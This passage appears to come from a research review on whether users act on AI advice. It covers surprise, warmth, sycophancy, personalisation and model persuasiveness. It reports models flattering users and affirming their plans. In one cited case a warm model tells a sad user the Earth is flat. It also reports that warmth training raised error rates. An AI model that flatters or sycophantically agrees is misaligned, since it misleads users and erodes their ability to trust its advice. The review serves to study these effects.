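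The penalty for surprise was 0.41 points for the chest discomfort and 0.16 for the diet. Landrum and colleagues attribute the difference to the higher risk of the chest discomfort. But they tested only one scenario at each level of risk, and the two kinds of surprise were different. Because staying at home with a heart attack can be fatal, while an unnecessary trip to hospital takes up an evening, a participant could find the reflux advice quite believable and still think that the patient should ignore it.

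In the UK trial of personal advice, by contrast, Luettgau and colleagues found that people followed surprising suggestions more often. This may be because the health advice lost credibility by contradicting what people believed, whereas a surprising suggestion about one's own life may simply be new. If the model suggests that the employee ask for three months' unpaid leave, she may never have thought of it, but it doesn't conflict with anything she believes. If it suggests updating her CV, she has probably already considered that and may have had reasons for not doing it.

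Novelty could also affect what people report. Weeks later, someone who took unpaid leave will remember that a chatbot suggested it, while someone who updated her CV may think it was her own idea. The UK trial found only a correlation, which users' motivation could again explain. The health experiment assigned surprise at random, so it is better evidence of cause, but its participants were deciding for a fictional patient and did not have to carry out the advice themselves. To settle the matter, researchers would have to vary novelty and credibility separately, for example by giving people some suggestions that are new but believable and others that are familiar but hard to believe.

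Being wary of surprising advice could still be a good policy if wrong advice is surprising more often than right advice. The formula for hedges applies here too, with surprise in place of the hedge. If users follow 80% of expected advice and 60% of surprising advice, and if half of the wrong advice but only a fifth of the right advice is surprising, selectivity is (0.8 − 0.6) × (0.5 − 0.2), or 6 points. If wrong advice is surprising less often than right advice, selectivity is negative. This is roughly what happened with the bare answers in the experiment by Kim and colleagues, where people agreed with 78% of the wrong answers and 67% of the right ones. Distrusting surprising advice therefore helps a user only on questions where her sense of what sounds right is already fairly accurate, which are the questions on which she least needs advice.

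In PsyPost's *People trust human nurses more than AI*, Landrum suggests that an AI system should explain surprising medical advice and where it comes from. But Landrum also asks whether the content of the justification would persuade people or merely its presence, and mentions a 1978 experiment by the psychologist Ellen Langer, in which people more readily let a stranger jump the queue for a photocopier if the stranger gave a reason, even an empty one. Results from Kim and colleagues give a partial answer, because the right answers in their study were mostly the surprising ones. An explanation alone raised agreement with right answers by 11 points, but also raised agreement with wrong answers by 5. Sources alone raised agreement with right answers by 6 points and cut agreement with wrong ones by 10. For surprising advice, links to good evidence look safer than a persuasive paragraph, as long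 as the pages are real and some users open them.

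## Warmth and flattery

Good advice can be unwelcome without being surprising. The employee probably knows that she ought to find another job before resigning, and she may not enjoy hearing it from a chatbot on a Sunday night. A developer could make the model friendlier in the hope that she will take the advice better, or could let it tell her what she wants to hear. People tend to call both of these warmth, but only one of them changes the recommendation:

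| Manner | Reply to "I'm going to resign tomorrow" |
|---|---|
| Plain | "Wait until you have another offer." |
| Friendly tone | "Hi! Let's work this out together. I'd wait until you've got another offer." |
| Empathy | "It must be draining to dread every Monday. Even so, wait until you have another offer." |
| Praise | "You were sensible to check your savings first. Wait until you have another offer." |
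| Agreement | "Yes, resign tomorrow." |

A model can therefore be warm without agreeing, and the reply that agrees with her here is not warm. Warmth, flattery and agreement are harder to separate in real conversations. Praise becomes flattery when the user has done nothing to earn it. Empathy can become agreement, as when a model moves from "That sounds exhausting", which accepts only the user's feelings, to "Your manager is treating you terribly", which accepts her side of a dispute.

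A model can even affirm a user by contradicting her. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user says she thinks she did something wrong and the model tells her she did what was right for her. The paper calls this social sycophancy.

### Friendly wrong answers

*The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) tested a warm style on 199 people. Each participant answered six multiple-choice questions on subjects such as plant biodiversity and man-eating animals, with an answer from GPT-4.1 on the same page. Three of the six answers were wrong. Some participants saw neutral answers, while others saw the same answers in a warm style, which opened with "Amazing question!", added emojis and emotional words, and closed with an offer to explore the topic further. Participants could visit any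 website, and a browser extension recorded where they went.

When the chatbot was wrong, warmth roughly doubled the odds that people would choose its answer (odds ratio 2.05, 95% confidence interval about 1.1 to 3.9). Someone who would accept half of the neutral chatbot's wrong answers would accept about 67% of the warm one's, with a plausible range of 52% to 80%.

Yazan and colleagues emphasise that this effect was statistically significant only for wrong answers. But the odds ratio for right answers was almost the same, at 1.93, and narrowly missed significance (p = 0.057). The experiment therefore gives little reason to think that warmth increases acceptance of wrong answers more than of right ones. Warmth probably made people accept more answers of both kinds, as explanations did in the experiment by Kim and colleagues, and such an increase has little effect on selectivity.

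Warmth had no detectable effect on accuracy. This is less surprising given that participants who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer still had to choose among three options, two of which were also wrong. The analysis may also understate warmth's effect because it adjusts for participants' general trust in chatbots, which the researchers measured after the task. If a friendly chatbot raised that trust, the adjustment removes part of the effect.

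Whether people checked an answer depended much more on the person than on the answer. Of the 199 participants, 82 visited ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 for none. People who trusted chatbots more were much less likely to check. Warmth had no detectable effect on who checked, though the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a sizeable one.

People who tended to consult other AI tools answered more accurately. Visiting a larger number of ordinary websites was not associated with better accuracy, perhaps because the researchers had taken the incorrect answer options from misleading search results.

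Liao and Sundar, in *Chat but Verify*, found that style also affects how credible false health advice seems. In their study, 477 people were told they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each participant sent it one prompt from a list and received false information in a more or a less conversational style. One of the false claims was that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy (McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*). Participants trusted the more conversational assistant more.

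Liao and Sundar attribute the effect to an assumption that machines are mechanical and can't make subjective judgments or detect emotions. A conversational style seems to keep people from thinking of the chatbot this way. This explanation doesn't depend on people liking the chatbot, so it would apply to a brisk but natural style as well as a friendly one.

The experiment also varied how people could check the information. Some participants had no way to check, some saw a small warning icon, some could click a button to verify the answer, and some had to click it before going on. Nearly half of those who could choose clicked the button. Credibility fell only among people who clicked, so the icon alone had no effect, much like the permanent banner in the study of warning labels. People who chose to click may have been suspicious already, so the compulsory click is a better test of the button's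 effect. Because all the information was false, the experiment can't show whether the button would also help people accept true information.

### An adviser that people would use again

Users may also return to a likeable adviser regardless of how good its advice is. In *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?*, Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues (2025) had 31 people play an investor described in a short text. Each person discussed four shares with an extroverted AI adviser and four with a conscientious one, then ranked the shares by how much they would like to invest in them. The researchers measured how closely these rankings correlated with an expert's.

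The average correlation was 0.26 with the conscientious adviser and 0.12 with the extroverted one. Yet people were more willing to use the extroverted adviser for their decisions (5.5 out of 7, compared with 4.9 for the conscientious one).

This result only weakly supports Yazan and colleagues' conclusion that users trust an extroverted adviser more even when its guidance is worse. Rank correlations based on four shares vary so much from person to person that a gap of 0.14 could easily be due to chance. Across all participants, trust in the two advisers did not differ detectably. People felt more content relying on the extroverted adviser only in an analysis of those whose preferences both advisers had understood reasonably well, and that result (p = 0.034) would not remain significant after correcting for the seven questions asked. The greater willingness to use the extroverted adviser (p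 = 0.005) would remain significant.

The two advisers differed in more than warmth. The prompts made the extroverted one more agreeable and open, but less conscientious and less anxious. It used more positive words and fewer that expressed uncertainty, and it tended to leave out serious drawbacks. Several participants described it as clear, assertive and cheerful, and the other as less confident. Participants may have been responding to its confidence, or to good news about their shares.

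### Training a model to be warm

The extroverted adviser's personality changed what it told people as well as how it sounded. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested whether tone and content can be separated. They collected 3,667 replies from real conversations with ChatGPT and instructed GPT-4o to rewrite each one more warmly while keeping its meaning and accuracy. They then trained five models on the rewritten replies and asked the original and warm versions of each model the same questions about trivia, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine.

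The warm versions gave wrong answers more often, by 7.4 percentage points on average and by 8.6 points on the medical questions. The gap was 11 points when the user's message also stated a wrong belief, and 11.9 points when the user said she was sad. In one example, a user who feels down says he thinks the Earth is flat, and the warm model sympathises and tells him he is right.

Ibrahim and colleagues ruled out several other explanations. They trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style, and this left accuracy about the same or improved it, so the retraining itself wasn't the cause. The warm models wrote shorter replies, but adjusting for length reduced the gap only to 7.0 points. Warm models also did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, apart from the smallest model, which did worse on the knowledge test. They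 refused harmful requests about as often, so a developer who ran only these tests would not notice the loss of accuracy.

System prompts with instructions to be warm had similar but smaller and less consistent effects. The researchers suggest that models may learn the trade-off from human writing, in which people often soften hard truths to be kind, or from raters who reward warmth over correctness.

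All five models are old by current standards, and Ibrahim and colleagues don't claim that every way of making a model warm has this drawback. They propose training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as a skilled therapist's replies, though they haven't tested this. The problem also occurs outside experiments. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o's personality over concerns about sycophancy.

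If warmth increased both a model's errors and users' acceptance of them, the two effects would compound. If a neutral model is wrong 20% of the time and users accept half of its wrong answers, 10 in every 100 answers mislead someone. If warmth raised the error rate to 27% and the acceptance of errors to 67%, roughly as in these two experiments, 18 in every 100 answers would mislead someone. This is only an illustration, because the experiments used different models and questions.

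### When the model takes the user's side

Uptake is harder to interpret when a model agrees with its users. Suppose 60 of 100 users mean to resign and 40 mean to stay. A model that endorses every plan has an uptake of 100% without changing any decisions. A model that advises everyone to stay, and changes the minds of 15 people, has an uptake of only 55%. A developer who compared the two figures would conclude that the sycophantic model was more influential.

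But being told you are right can have its own effects, which Cheng and colleagues measured in three experiments with 2,405 people in the US. In two of these, participants imagined themselves in a dilemma from a Reddit forum whose readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong. They then read a reply that either affirmed or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives in eight turns with a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model. Afterwards everyone rated, from 1 to 7, how far they had been in the right and how willing they were to make amends, for instance by apologising.

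| Experiment | Participants | Effect of sycophancy on feeling in the right | Effect on willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dilemma, warm or neutral style | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dilemma, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Participant's own conflict | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The effects were smallest, but still present, where people knew the situation best. Participants also wrote messages to the other person in the conflict. In an exploratory analysis, 75% apologised or admitted fault after a non-sycophantic reply, compared with 50% after a sycophantic one. Writing an apology is closer to acting than rating one's willingness to apologise, but it is still far from calling the person to apologise.

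These figures compare people who were told they were right with people who were told they were wrong. Cheng and colleagues included no neutral reply, because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. Some of the gap may therefore come from criticism making people more willing to apologise, and not only from sycophancy making them less willing. The total gap matters to a developer choosing between the two kinds of model, but it doesn't measure the harm done by sycophancy compared with no advice.

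One likely reason for the effect is that the sycophantic replies considered the other person's point of view less often. People still tended to see these replies as impartial, and some called the sycophantic model objective or fair. Participants rated it 6% to 9% higher on trust and were 13% more inclined to use it again. Labelling a reply as human or AI changed how much people trusted it, but didn't detectably change its influence on their judgments.

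Ordinary models often behave like the sycophantic one. Cheng and colleagues gave 11 models the accounts of people whom Reddit readers had judged to be in the wrong, and on average the models affirmed what the person had done in 51% of cases. Maier and colleagues object to using Reddit as the human standard because people go there to argue. In their donation experiment, which used ordinary participants as the human advisers, 87% of the AI advisers and 47% of the human ones affirmed the user's plan. So the difference between models and people isn't just a product of Reddit, though people evidently affirm often too.

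Despite this gap, people gave about as much to charity after talking to the AI as after talking to a person. This is consistent with the experiments on conflicts, because few people in the donation experiment had an adviser who disagreed with them. Advisers challenged the user's plan outright in none of the AI conversations and only 3% of the human ones. Splitting a prize with a charity also involves little wrongdoing for an adviser to excuse. The experiment does suggest why users seldom object to sycophancy. The more an adviser seemed to agree with them, the less manipulative they thought it was, whether it was a person or an AI.

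The UK trial of personal advice is the only one of these studies in which researchers asked people weeks later what they had done. Luettgau and colleagues used a model to grade how sycophantic each conversation was, and found no detectable relationship between the overall grade and whether people followed the advice. But when they examined the grade's components separately, people reported following the advice more often if the conversation contained more flattery of the user or more of what the researchers call validation seeking.

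The researchers ran this second analysis after seeing the first, and because they examined several components, some may stand out by chance. Users' motivation could also explain the link, as it could the trial's other correlations. The result is mainly a good reason to assign flattery at random in a future trial.

### Unwelcome advice

Despite these problems, there is a reasonable case for warmth. A doctor who has to tell a patient to stop drinking will usually try to be kind, because a patient who feels judged may stop listening or not come back. Similarly, the employee who gets a curt "Wait until you have another offer" can close the chat and ask a more agreeable model. The finding that people are more inclined to return to a sycophantic model makes this a real concern. If honest disagreement drives some users away, warmth could help keep them.

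The strength of this case depends on how warmth works. If warmth raises trust, it should make users more likely to follow bad advice and good advice about equally. If it discourages checking, the effect is worse, because checking would have caught some of the bad advice. But warmth could also make people more open to bad news. It would then mainly make users more likely to follow advice they resist, which would be a benefit whenever the resistance was a mistake.

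The results on false health advice give some evidence that warmth affects trust. There is no evidence yet that it affects checking, since the friendly chatbot in the quiz didn't detectably change whether participants looked elsewhere. The most direct test of openness was the first experiment on conflicts, in which participants read that they were in the wrong, in either a warm, human-like style or a neutral, machine-like one. The style made no detectable difference to how far they felt in the right or how willing they were to make amends.

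Sycophancy increased moral trust, or belief in the model's integrity, by less when the style was warm. Perhaps warmth made participants resent the critical replies less, as the case for warmth predicts, or perhaps affirmation in a gushing style seemed insincere. The result was barely significant. Participants were also imagining themselves in a stranger's quarrel, so the criticism can't have upset them much, and a kind tone had little chance to help.

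The effect of warmth may also depend on how unsure the user is. Yazan and colleagues think that when people find sources that contradict the chatbot, its warmth makes them more likely to side with it. This would explain why a friendly style mattered for obscure quiz questions but not for moral dilemmas, on which most people have a view of their own. Confident wording likewise mattered most to people with no answer of their own. But none of these experiments varied how unsure users were. And if people found fewer sources that contradicted right answers, warmth should have mattered less for those answers, but its effect was similar.

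If the explanation is correct, warmth will have the least effect on the employee who has firmly decided to resign, even though she is the person the case for warmth is about. It will have the most effect on someone who is wavering, and will push her towards whatever the model recommends.

Other evidence for warmth is mixed. Yazan and colleagues, whose flood-barrier experiment crossed warmth with tailoring, cite earlier work in which warm and competent chatbots were better at persuading people to give to charity. But in a pilot study for *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (2026), a paper on exercise-coaching chatbots, participants found the version without empathy more enjoyable and satisfying. The empathetic version expressed empathy in every message and wrote longer replies, which made it seem slightly less natural. One sentence of sympathy before "wait until you have another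 offer" may well help the employee, but sympathy in every reply would probably become irritating.

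## Personalisation and memory

A developer can make a model warm towards every user with the same few instructions. To personalise its advice, a model also needs information about the user, perhaps from a questionnaire or from past conversations. Studies use the word "personalisation" for several things that a model can do with this information. Suppose it knows that the employee has two months' wages saved, values security and goes climbing at weekends:

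| What the model does | Reply |
|---|---|
| Nothing personal | "Wait until you have another offer." |
| Fits the advice to her circumstances | "Save one more month's wages before you resign. That would cover a three-month search." |
| Aims its argument at her traits | "Wait until you have another offer. A steady wage will give you peace of mind." |
| Frames its explanation in terms of her hobby | "Wait until you have another offer. You wouldn't let go of one hold before finding the next." |
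| Uses its memory of past conversations | "On Monday you said you might be able to change teams. Ask about that before you resign." |

A model can personalise how it presents a recommendation without changing the recommendation itself, for example by matching an argument to the user's traits or an explanation to their hobby. It can also fit the advice to the user's circumstances, which can change the recommendation, perhaps to something the user finds easier to do. A model that remembers earlier conversations could use them to change its recommendation, to choose an argument or only to sound familiar.

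Some kinds of personalisation are also easier to see than others. The employee will notice the reference to climbing, but she may read the line about peace of mind without realising that a more adventurous user would get a different one.

### Five days of advice about relationships

In a randomised trial at Google DeepMind, Akbulut and colleagues compared memory with a questionnaire as ways to personalise a model. The 992 people in their analysis talked to a model for 15 to 20 minutes on each of five days, about topics such as personal boundaries and forgiveness. The control group's model had no information about them. The survey group's model had a summary of a long questionnaire about their work, personality, politics, hobbies and recent life events. The memory group's model had a summary of their conversations on previous days. After each conversation, participants rated from 1 to 7 how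 strongly they agreed that they would act on that day's advice.

On day one, both personalised groups were less inclined to act than the control group. The memory group's average rating was 0.34 points lower (d = −0.35) and the survey group's was 0.39 points lower (d = −0.41). Here d measures each gap in standard deviations, but the researchers left lasting differences between participants out of the standard deviation. Going by the variances they report, including those differences would shrink both gaps to about a quarter of a standard deviation.

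Memory can't have caused the memory group's gap on day one, because there were no earlier conversations to remember. But that group's model already had the same personalisation instructions as the survey group's, and Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that this may explain the difference. Under those instructions, very few replies should be generic, and the model should weave in personal details without announcing them. A model with no such details might make oddly specific suggestions. The personalised prompt, as printed, also included an instruction to match the user's tone and emotional intensity, which the control prompt did not. A model that matches a hesitant user's tone may give hesitant advice.

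Akbulut and colleagues also suggest that people may find it intrusive when a model seems to know them before they are used to it. This could apply to the survey group but hardly to the memory group. By the end of the study, neither group found the chatbot detectably creepier than the control group did. If the prompts lowered the memory group's ratings, they probably lowered the survey group's by a similar amount. In that case, the questionnaire itself may have made almost no difference on day one, since the two gaps differed by only 0.05 points.

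Ratings rose over the five days in all three groups. The control group's rose by 0.08 points a day, or about 0.3 points by day five, roughly the amount by which the personalised groups had started lower. Repetition may not fully explain the rise, because the topics also changed. The first task was to draw up a "blueprint" for a healthy relationship, and the last was to plan a difficult conversation, which gives people much more to act on.

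The survey group's ratings rose faster than the control group's, which would narrow the gap between them to about 0.2 points by day five, but the difference in trend was only just significant (p = 0.046). The memory group's gap with the control group had narrowed only to about 0.26 points. Its ratings rose by about 0.08 points more than the control group's over the five days, with a plausible range from −0.12 to 0.28. This trend is the trial's best evidence on memory, because the instructions stayed the same while the store of memories grew. A few days of memory don't seem to make people much more willing to act on advice.

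After the last conversation, participants listed uses for a paperclip. They expected 10 cents for each valid use and a $2 bonus if every use was valid. They could copy from twenty suggestions the researchers had prepared, half of which were supposedly impossible. The memory group copied about 0.5 more plausible suggestions than the control group (d = 0.17), but not detectably more impossible ones.

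This is only weak evidence that people became more selective. The result for plausible suggestions was exploratory, and the data are also compatible with an increase of up to about 0.5 for impossible ones. At least one use classed as "impossible", replacing a compass needle, is possible with a magnetised paperclip. Everyone also received the same suggestions, so the task shows at most that people became more willing to accept ideas from a familiar assistant, not that they preferred ideas tailored to them.

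### Explanations framed in terms of a job or hobby

The flood-barrier experiment by Yazan and colleagues isolates framing much better, because the assistant used the same arguments against the experts with all 407 participants. For about half of them, it mentioned their background and then explained the arguments with analogies and terms from their work, studies or hobbies. The researchers combined this with either a neutral or a warm style. The table shows how many points participants' confidence in the experts fell, on a scale from 0 to 100:

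| | Ordinary explanation | Explanation framed in terms of the participant's background |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral style | 11.5 | 4.4 |
| Warm style | 4.0 | 8.2 |

The neutral assistant with ordinary explanations persuaded people most. After adjustment for differences between participants, framing made the neutral assistant 7.6 points less persuasive and the warm assistant 4.1 points more persuasive, though the increase could be due to chance. The effect of framing differed by 11.7 points between the two assistants (95% confidence interval 2.3 to 21.1). The warm assistant with framing was not detectably more persuasive than the neutral assistant without it, and the estimate was 3.6 points lower.

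Yazan and colleagues suggest that personal references may suit a warm assistant but clash with a neutral style. They also suggest that the analogies may have diluted the arguments, since a comparison with the user's hobby adds nothing to the case against a flood-barrier budget. Dilution alone can't explain the results, because framing lengthened the answers equally in both styles but reduced persuasion only in the neutral one.

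The effect on decisions was much less clear. Among people who had first approved the experts' budget, 60% rejected it after talking to the neutral assistant with ordinary explanations, compared with 54% to 58% in the other three groups. Only about 70 people in each group had first approved the budget, so the study could easily have missed even a true difference of ten points.

Framing did make the answers easier to read, as measured by a standard formula based on word and sentence length. It might therefore be more useful when a user can't follow the advice, for instance when the employee doesn't understand her pension options, but the experiment didn't test this.

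### Arguments aimed at a type of person

Other studies are more favourable to tailoring. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) used GPT-3 to write one iPhone advertisement for someone "extraverted and enthusiastic" and another for someone "reserved and quiet". Participants compared the two, and the more extraverted they were, the more persuasive they found the first. Matching advertisements to openness had a similar effect, but matching them to agreeableness did not. Telling people that an AI had written the advertisements for different personalities did not detectably weaken the effects.

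It is less clear whether matching a message to someone's personality changes what they would do. In one experiment, participants saw several advertisements for a phone and said how much they would pay for it. Participants one standard deviation higher in extraversion offered about $33 more after seeing the advertisement designed for extraverts, adjusting for their answers to the other advertisements. But when Matz and colleagues showed each person only one version, matching had no detectable effect on what people would pay for the phone or donate to a politician, though people still rated the matching messages as more effective. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (2024) also found that people rated real political advertisements as more persuasive when these matched their openness, but such ratings don't show that the advertisements persuaded anyone.

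*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) measured opinions before and after a short online debate. Each of the 900 participants debated either another person or GPT-4, arguing an assigned side of a question such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Some opponents had information about the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and politics.

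When GPT-4 had this information, the odds of participants agreeing more with their opponent were 81% higher than in debates between people without it. When GPT-4 lacked the information, the odds were 22% higher, which could be due to chance. The information therefore raised GPT-4's odds by a factor of about 1.5 (1.81 ÷ 1.22), a difference that just reached significance (p = 0.04). Human debaters with the same information did no better than those without it, though they had only a few minutes to use it.

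GPT-4 wrote in much the same style whether or not it knew about the participant. Salvi and colleagues suspect that this knowledge instead changed which issues it raised. For example, it might tell a parent that school uniforms save money and tell a teacher that they reduce arguments in class. If so, GPT-4 found considerations that mattered more in that person's life, which goes beyond adapting its tone to a type of person and is close to fitting advice to circumstances.

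Other research on political messages found little benefit from tailoring. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, report that using people's demographics did not make a model's messages more persuasive, but they tested only one model with one kind of prompt and don't rule out that tailoring can work. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, a much larger study of 19 models, also found only a small effect from personalisation. In all these experiments on traits and demographics, the model had a fixed product or position to promote, whereas an adviser can change the recommendation to suit the user.

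### Preferring a personalised model

Developers can easily find out whether users like a personalised model, but that doesn't tell them whether users will follow its advice. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) brought back 530 people from 52 countries who had rated models' replies two years earlier. Each person talked to four models without knowing which was which: a standard model, one with the participant's details in its system prompt, one with extra training on everyone's earlier ratings, and one with similar training that also adjusted it to the individual participant.

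| Model | Share of first replies chosen as best | Average rating out of 100, compared with the standard model |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on ratings and adjusted to the participant | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Trained on everyone's ratings | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Standard model | 22.0% | – |
| Participant's details in the system prompt | 17.7% | −3.6 |

Training on people's ratings in general produced most of the improvement, and adjusting the model to the individual added only about 1.5 points. Putting personal details in the system prompt made a model less popular than the standard one, largely because its replies were shorter and participants strongly favoured longer first replies.

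Luettgau and colleagues also put personal details in the system prompt, but people reported following that model's advice more often. The two studies used different models and tasks, so their results don't contradict each other. Still, a developer who looked only at preferences might have dropped a feature that makes people follow advice more often.

Even within the PRISM-X experiment, participants' stated preferences were a poor guide to their behaviour. They spoke first, or wrote most, to the model they said they preferred only about 30% to 39% of the time, compared with 25% if they had picked at random. Kirk and colleagues did not measure whether participants followed advice. The two models trained on ratings were more sycophantic, and participants tended to rate sycophantic replies higher. A model could therefore become more popular by endorsing whatever users already planned to do.

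### Whether fit with circumstances explains the results

Personalisation may lead people to act only when it makes the advice fit their circumstances, which could explain the mixed results. Visible tailoring, such as mentioning the user's job or hobby, would then not make users more likely to act by itself.

The UK trial of personal advice is the main evidence for this explanation. The personalised model had participants' demographic details, questionnaire scores and answers about the part of their lives they wanted to discuss. This information raised the share who reported following the advice by about four percentage points, without detectably changing advice density. Luettgau and colleagues suggest that it made the advice more feasible and useful. Participants with the personalised model also had slightly better well-being at the follow-up than those with the non-personalised one, which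 is consistent with its advice suiting them better.

The explanation can also account for some of the weaker results. The questionnaire in the five-day trial was mostly about people's personality, values and habits rather than the relationship they later discussed, so the model had less relevant information for tailoring its advice. In the flood-barrier experiment, the decision was about an invented city, so mentioning a participant's hobby could not make it any more relevant to her life. Yazan and colleagues also cite an experiment in which explanations that matched users' own criteria for a decision increased agreement with AI advice in two of three tasks.

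But Luettgau and colleagues did not separate fit from other uses of personal information. Their model could also have used that information to choose arguments that suited people's moods, or to make people feel known. They found a small and uncertain increase in what people said they had done, while the five-day trial measured only what people intended to do. These differences could explain the contrasting results even if fit had no effect.

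There is also little evidence that visible tailoring is generally harmful. It did not detectably reduce persuasion when the assistant was warm, and matched advertisements kept their appeal when people knew about the matching. However, the disclosure about the advertisements was fairly mild, since participants learned that the advertisements suited different personalities but not that anyone had profiled them.

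A profile may matter less in a long conversation, because the employee can tell the model about her savings herself. The profile would then help only with facts she leaves out. This might be why the effect in the UK trial was small, since participants had 20 minutes to describe their problems. If so, personal information should make more difference when people ask one question and read one answer.

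A direct test would separately vary whether the advice is fitted to the user's circumstances and whether the reply mentions them. One group would get generic advice, and a second would get the same advice after "Based on what you've told me". A third would get fitted advice without that phrase, and a fourth would get fitted advice with it. The explanation would be wrong if people acted on generic advice as often as on fitted advice, or if the phrase alone increased action as much as real fit did.

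As with concrete advice, the researchers would need to record what people did about their problem as well as whether they followed the advice. Saving one more month's wages may take less effort than finding a new job, so more people could follow the fitted advice simply because it is easier to follow.

The information a model has about a user may also be wrong. If the employee has spent half her savings since she last mentioned them, a model that relies on the old figure may advise her to resign too early. She can correct the figure if the response includes it, as in "You had two months' wages saved in May", but otherwise she may never notice the mistake. Showing users the information could therefore make them more selective about which advice they follow, even if it doesn't make them act more often.

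Akbulut and colleagues told their personalised models not to reveal that they had a summary of the user's survey or past conversations, so their trial can't show whether openness helps. Users seem to want some control over what a model uses. In a survey after the PRISM-X experiment, people gave an average acceptability rating of 74 out of 100 to personalisation methods that use preferences they have deliberately expressed, and 53 to methods that rely on information such as demographics, chat history or psychological characteristics.

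### Months of memory

Commercial assistants can remember far more than these experiments allowed. Luettgau and colleagues note that some may draw on tens or even hundreds of conversations, and suggest that personalisation could have a larger effect in ordinary use than in their trial. Akbulut and colleagues cite an earlier longitudinal trial in which access to chat history led people to see an AI more as a friend than a tool, without making it more appealing. None of these studies measured how often users acted on a model's advice as it accumulated months of memories.

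Besides improving the fit of each reply, a long memory could let a model follow up on its own advice. The model can ask the employee whether she sent the two applications they discussed last week, and help her if she didn't. In the five-day trial, the topic changed daily, so the model had little reason to return to earlier suggestions. Reminders could matter a great deal for advice that takes repeated effort, especially since the influence of a single persuasive conversation mostly fades within months.

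Memory might also lead people to reveal more, which would give the model more to remember. In an exploratory analysis, Akbulut and colleagues found that the number of personal disclosures grew faster in the memory group than in the control group, although participants did not report that their conversations were more intimate. The extra information could improve a model's advice, but it could also help a sycophantic model predict what the user wants to hear.

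A developer could measure these effects by randomly assigning new users to an assistant with or without memory, then asking them over several months what they had done about their problems. A third group could have an assistant that remembers their circumstances but never mentions its earlier advice. Comparing the two groups with memory would show how much of any increase in action came from reminders rather than from better-tailored advice.

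## Why some models influence users more than others

Two developers can make different choices about all these features, so the same user may get different replies from their models. Suppose the employee asks two assistants whether to resign and acts on the advice of only one. The assistants may have recommended different things, or they may have recommended the same thing but presented it differently, with only one citing figures about job searches. Or the replies may have been equally good, and she may have acted on the one from the company she trusts more.

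### Two models and one pension

The Korean pension experiment shows why a simple comparison of uptake can't separate these explanations. One GPT model recommended an aggressive portfolio and another recommended a conservative one. In a simplified version, the conservative model recommends putting 20% in shares, the aggressive model recommends 70%, and everyone already plans to put in 25%. A researcher counts people as following the advice if they end up within ten percentage points of the recommended share. If nobody changes their plan, uptake is 100% for the conservative model and zero for the aggressive one, though neither has influenced anyone.

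Pass-through avoids this mistake, but it gives a single figure for the pair of models. The conservative model may have led people to take less risk, the aggressive one may have led them to take more, or both. A third group that received no advice would show which happened. Even then, one model might have had more influence because its portfolio was more appealing, not because it made a better case.

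To separate the explanations, a researcher has to vary one thing at a time:

| What varies | What stays the same | What a difference in uptake would show |
|---|---|---|
| The recommendation | The style and the brand name | People accept some recommendations more readily |
| The model that writes the reply | The recommendation and the brand name | One model presents the advice more persuasively |
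| The brand name | The whole reply | People defer more to one company |

A developer's logs can't replace such experiments, because users choose their own assistant. People who pay for one assistant may be more willing to act on its advice than people who try another for free.

In most comparisons of models, researchers vary which model writes the reply but tell every model which position to argue, so the models can't differ in what they recommend.

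### Nineteen models on 707 political issues

The largest comparison of this kind is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, published in *Science* in December 2025. Its three experiments covered 19 models and 707 political issues, and 42,357 people in the UK took part a total of 76,977 times. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked for about nine minutes with a model instructed to argue for it, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers compared them with a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

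| Change | Effect on persuasion |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computation in training, with the same post-training | +1.8 points |
| The March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | +3.5 points |
| A reward model that picks persuasive replies, with open models | +2.3 points |
| The same method, with commercial models | +0.6 points |
| A prompt to use facts and evidence, instead of only "be persuasive" | +2.3 points |
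| Information about the participant | +0.4 points |

To isolate the effect of scale, the researchers gave open models of very different sizes the same post-training on 100,000 ordinary conversations. In the first experiment, the smallest model moved opinion by 1.2 points. The largest, trained with about 5,000 times as much computation, moved it by 8.7 points.

Among commercial models, the link with scale was much weaker, at 0.3 points for each tenfold increase, with a plausible range from −1.2 to 1.9. Scale may still matter for the best models, since there were only a few of them and each developer's own undisclosed post-training could easily hide an effect of size.

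The two versions of GPT-4o show how much post-training can matter. As far as outsiders know, they were the same size, but the newer one was considerably more persuasive. It also beat GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, both of which were probably much larger. Gaining 3.5 points from scale alone would take about 160 times as much computation, according to the study's overall estimate of the effect of scale. Brand doesn't explain the gap either, because both versions had the same name. A developer could therefore make its assistant noticeably more persuasive through an update, and users would have no obvious way to tell.

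Prompting had effects of a similar size. The researchers tried eight prompts, including one for storytelling. The prompt to use facts and evidence worked best, moving opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the basic instruction to be persuasive. Prompts to appeal to the participant's moral values, or to draw out the participant's views before arguing, did worse than the basic one.

The prompt also affected the gap between models. When prompted to use facts and evidence, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under the other prompts, and its lead over the older version was larger. A ranking of models therefore holds only for the prompts researchers used to test them. A company that builds a product on a model writes its own system prompt, so its product could be more or less influential than the model the developer tested.

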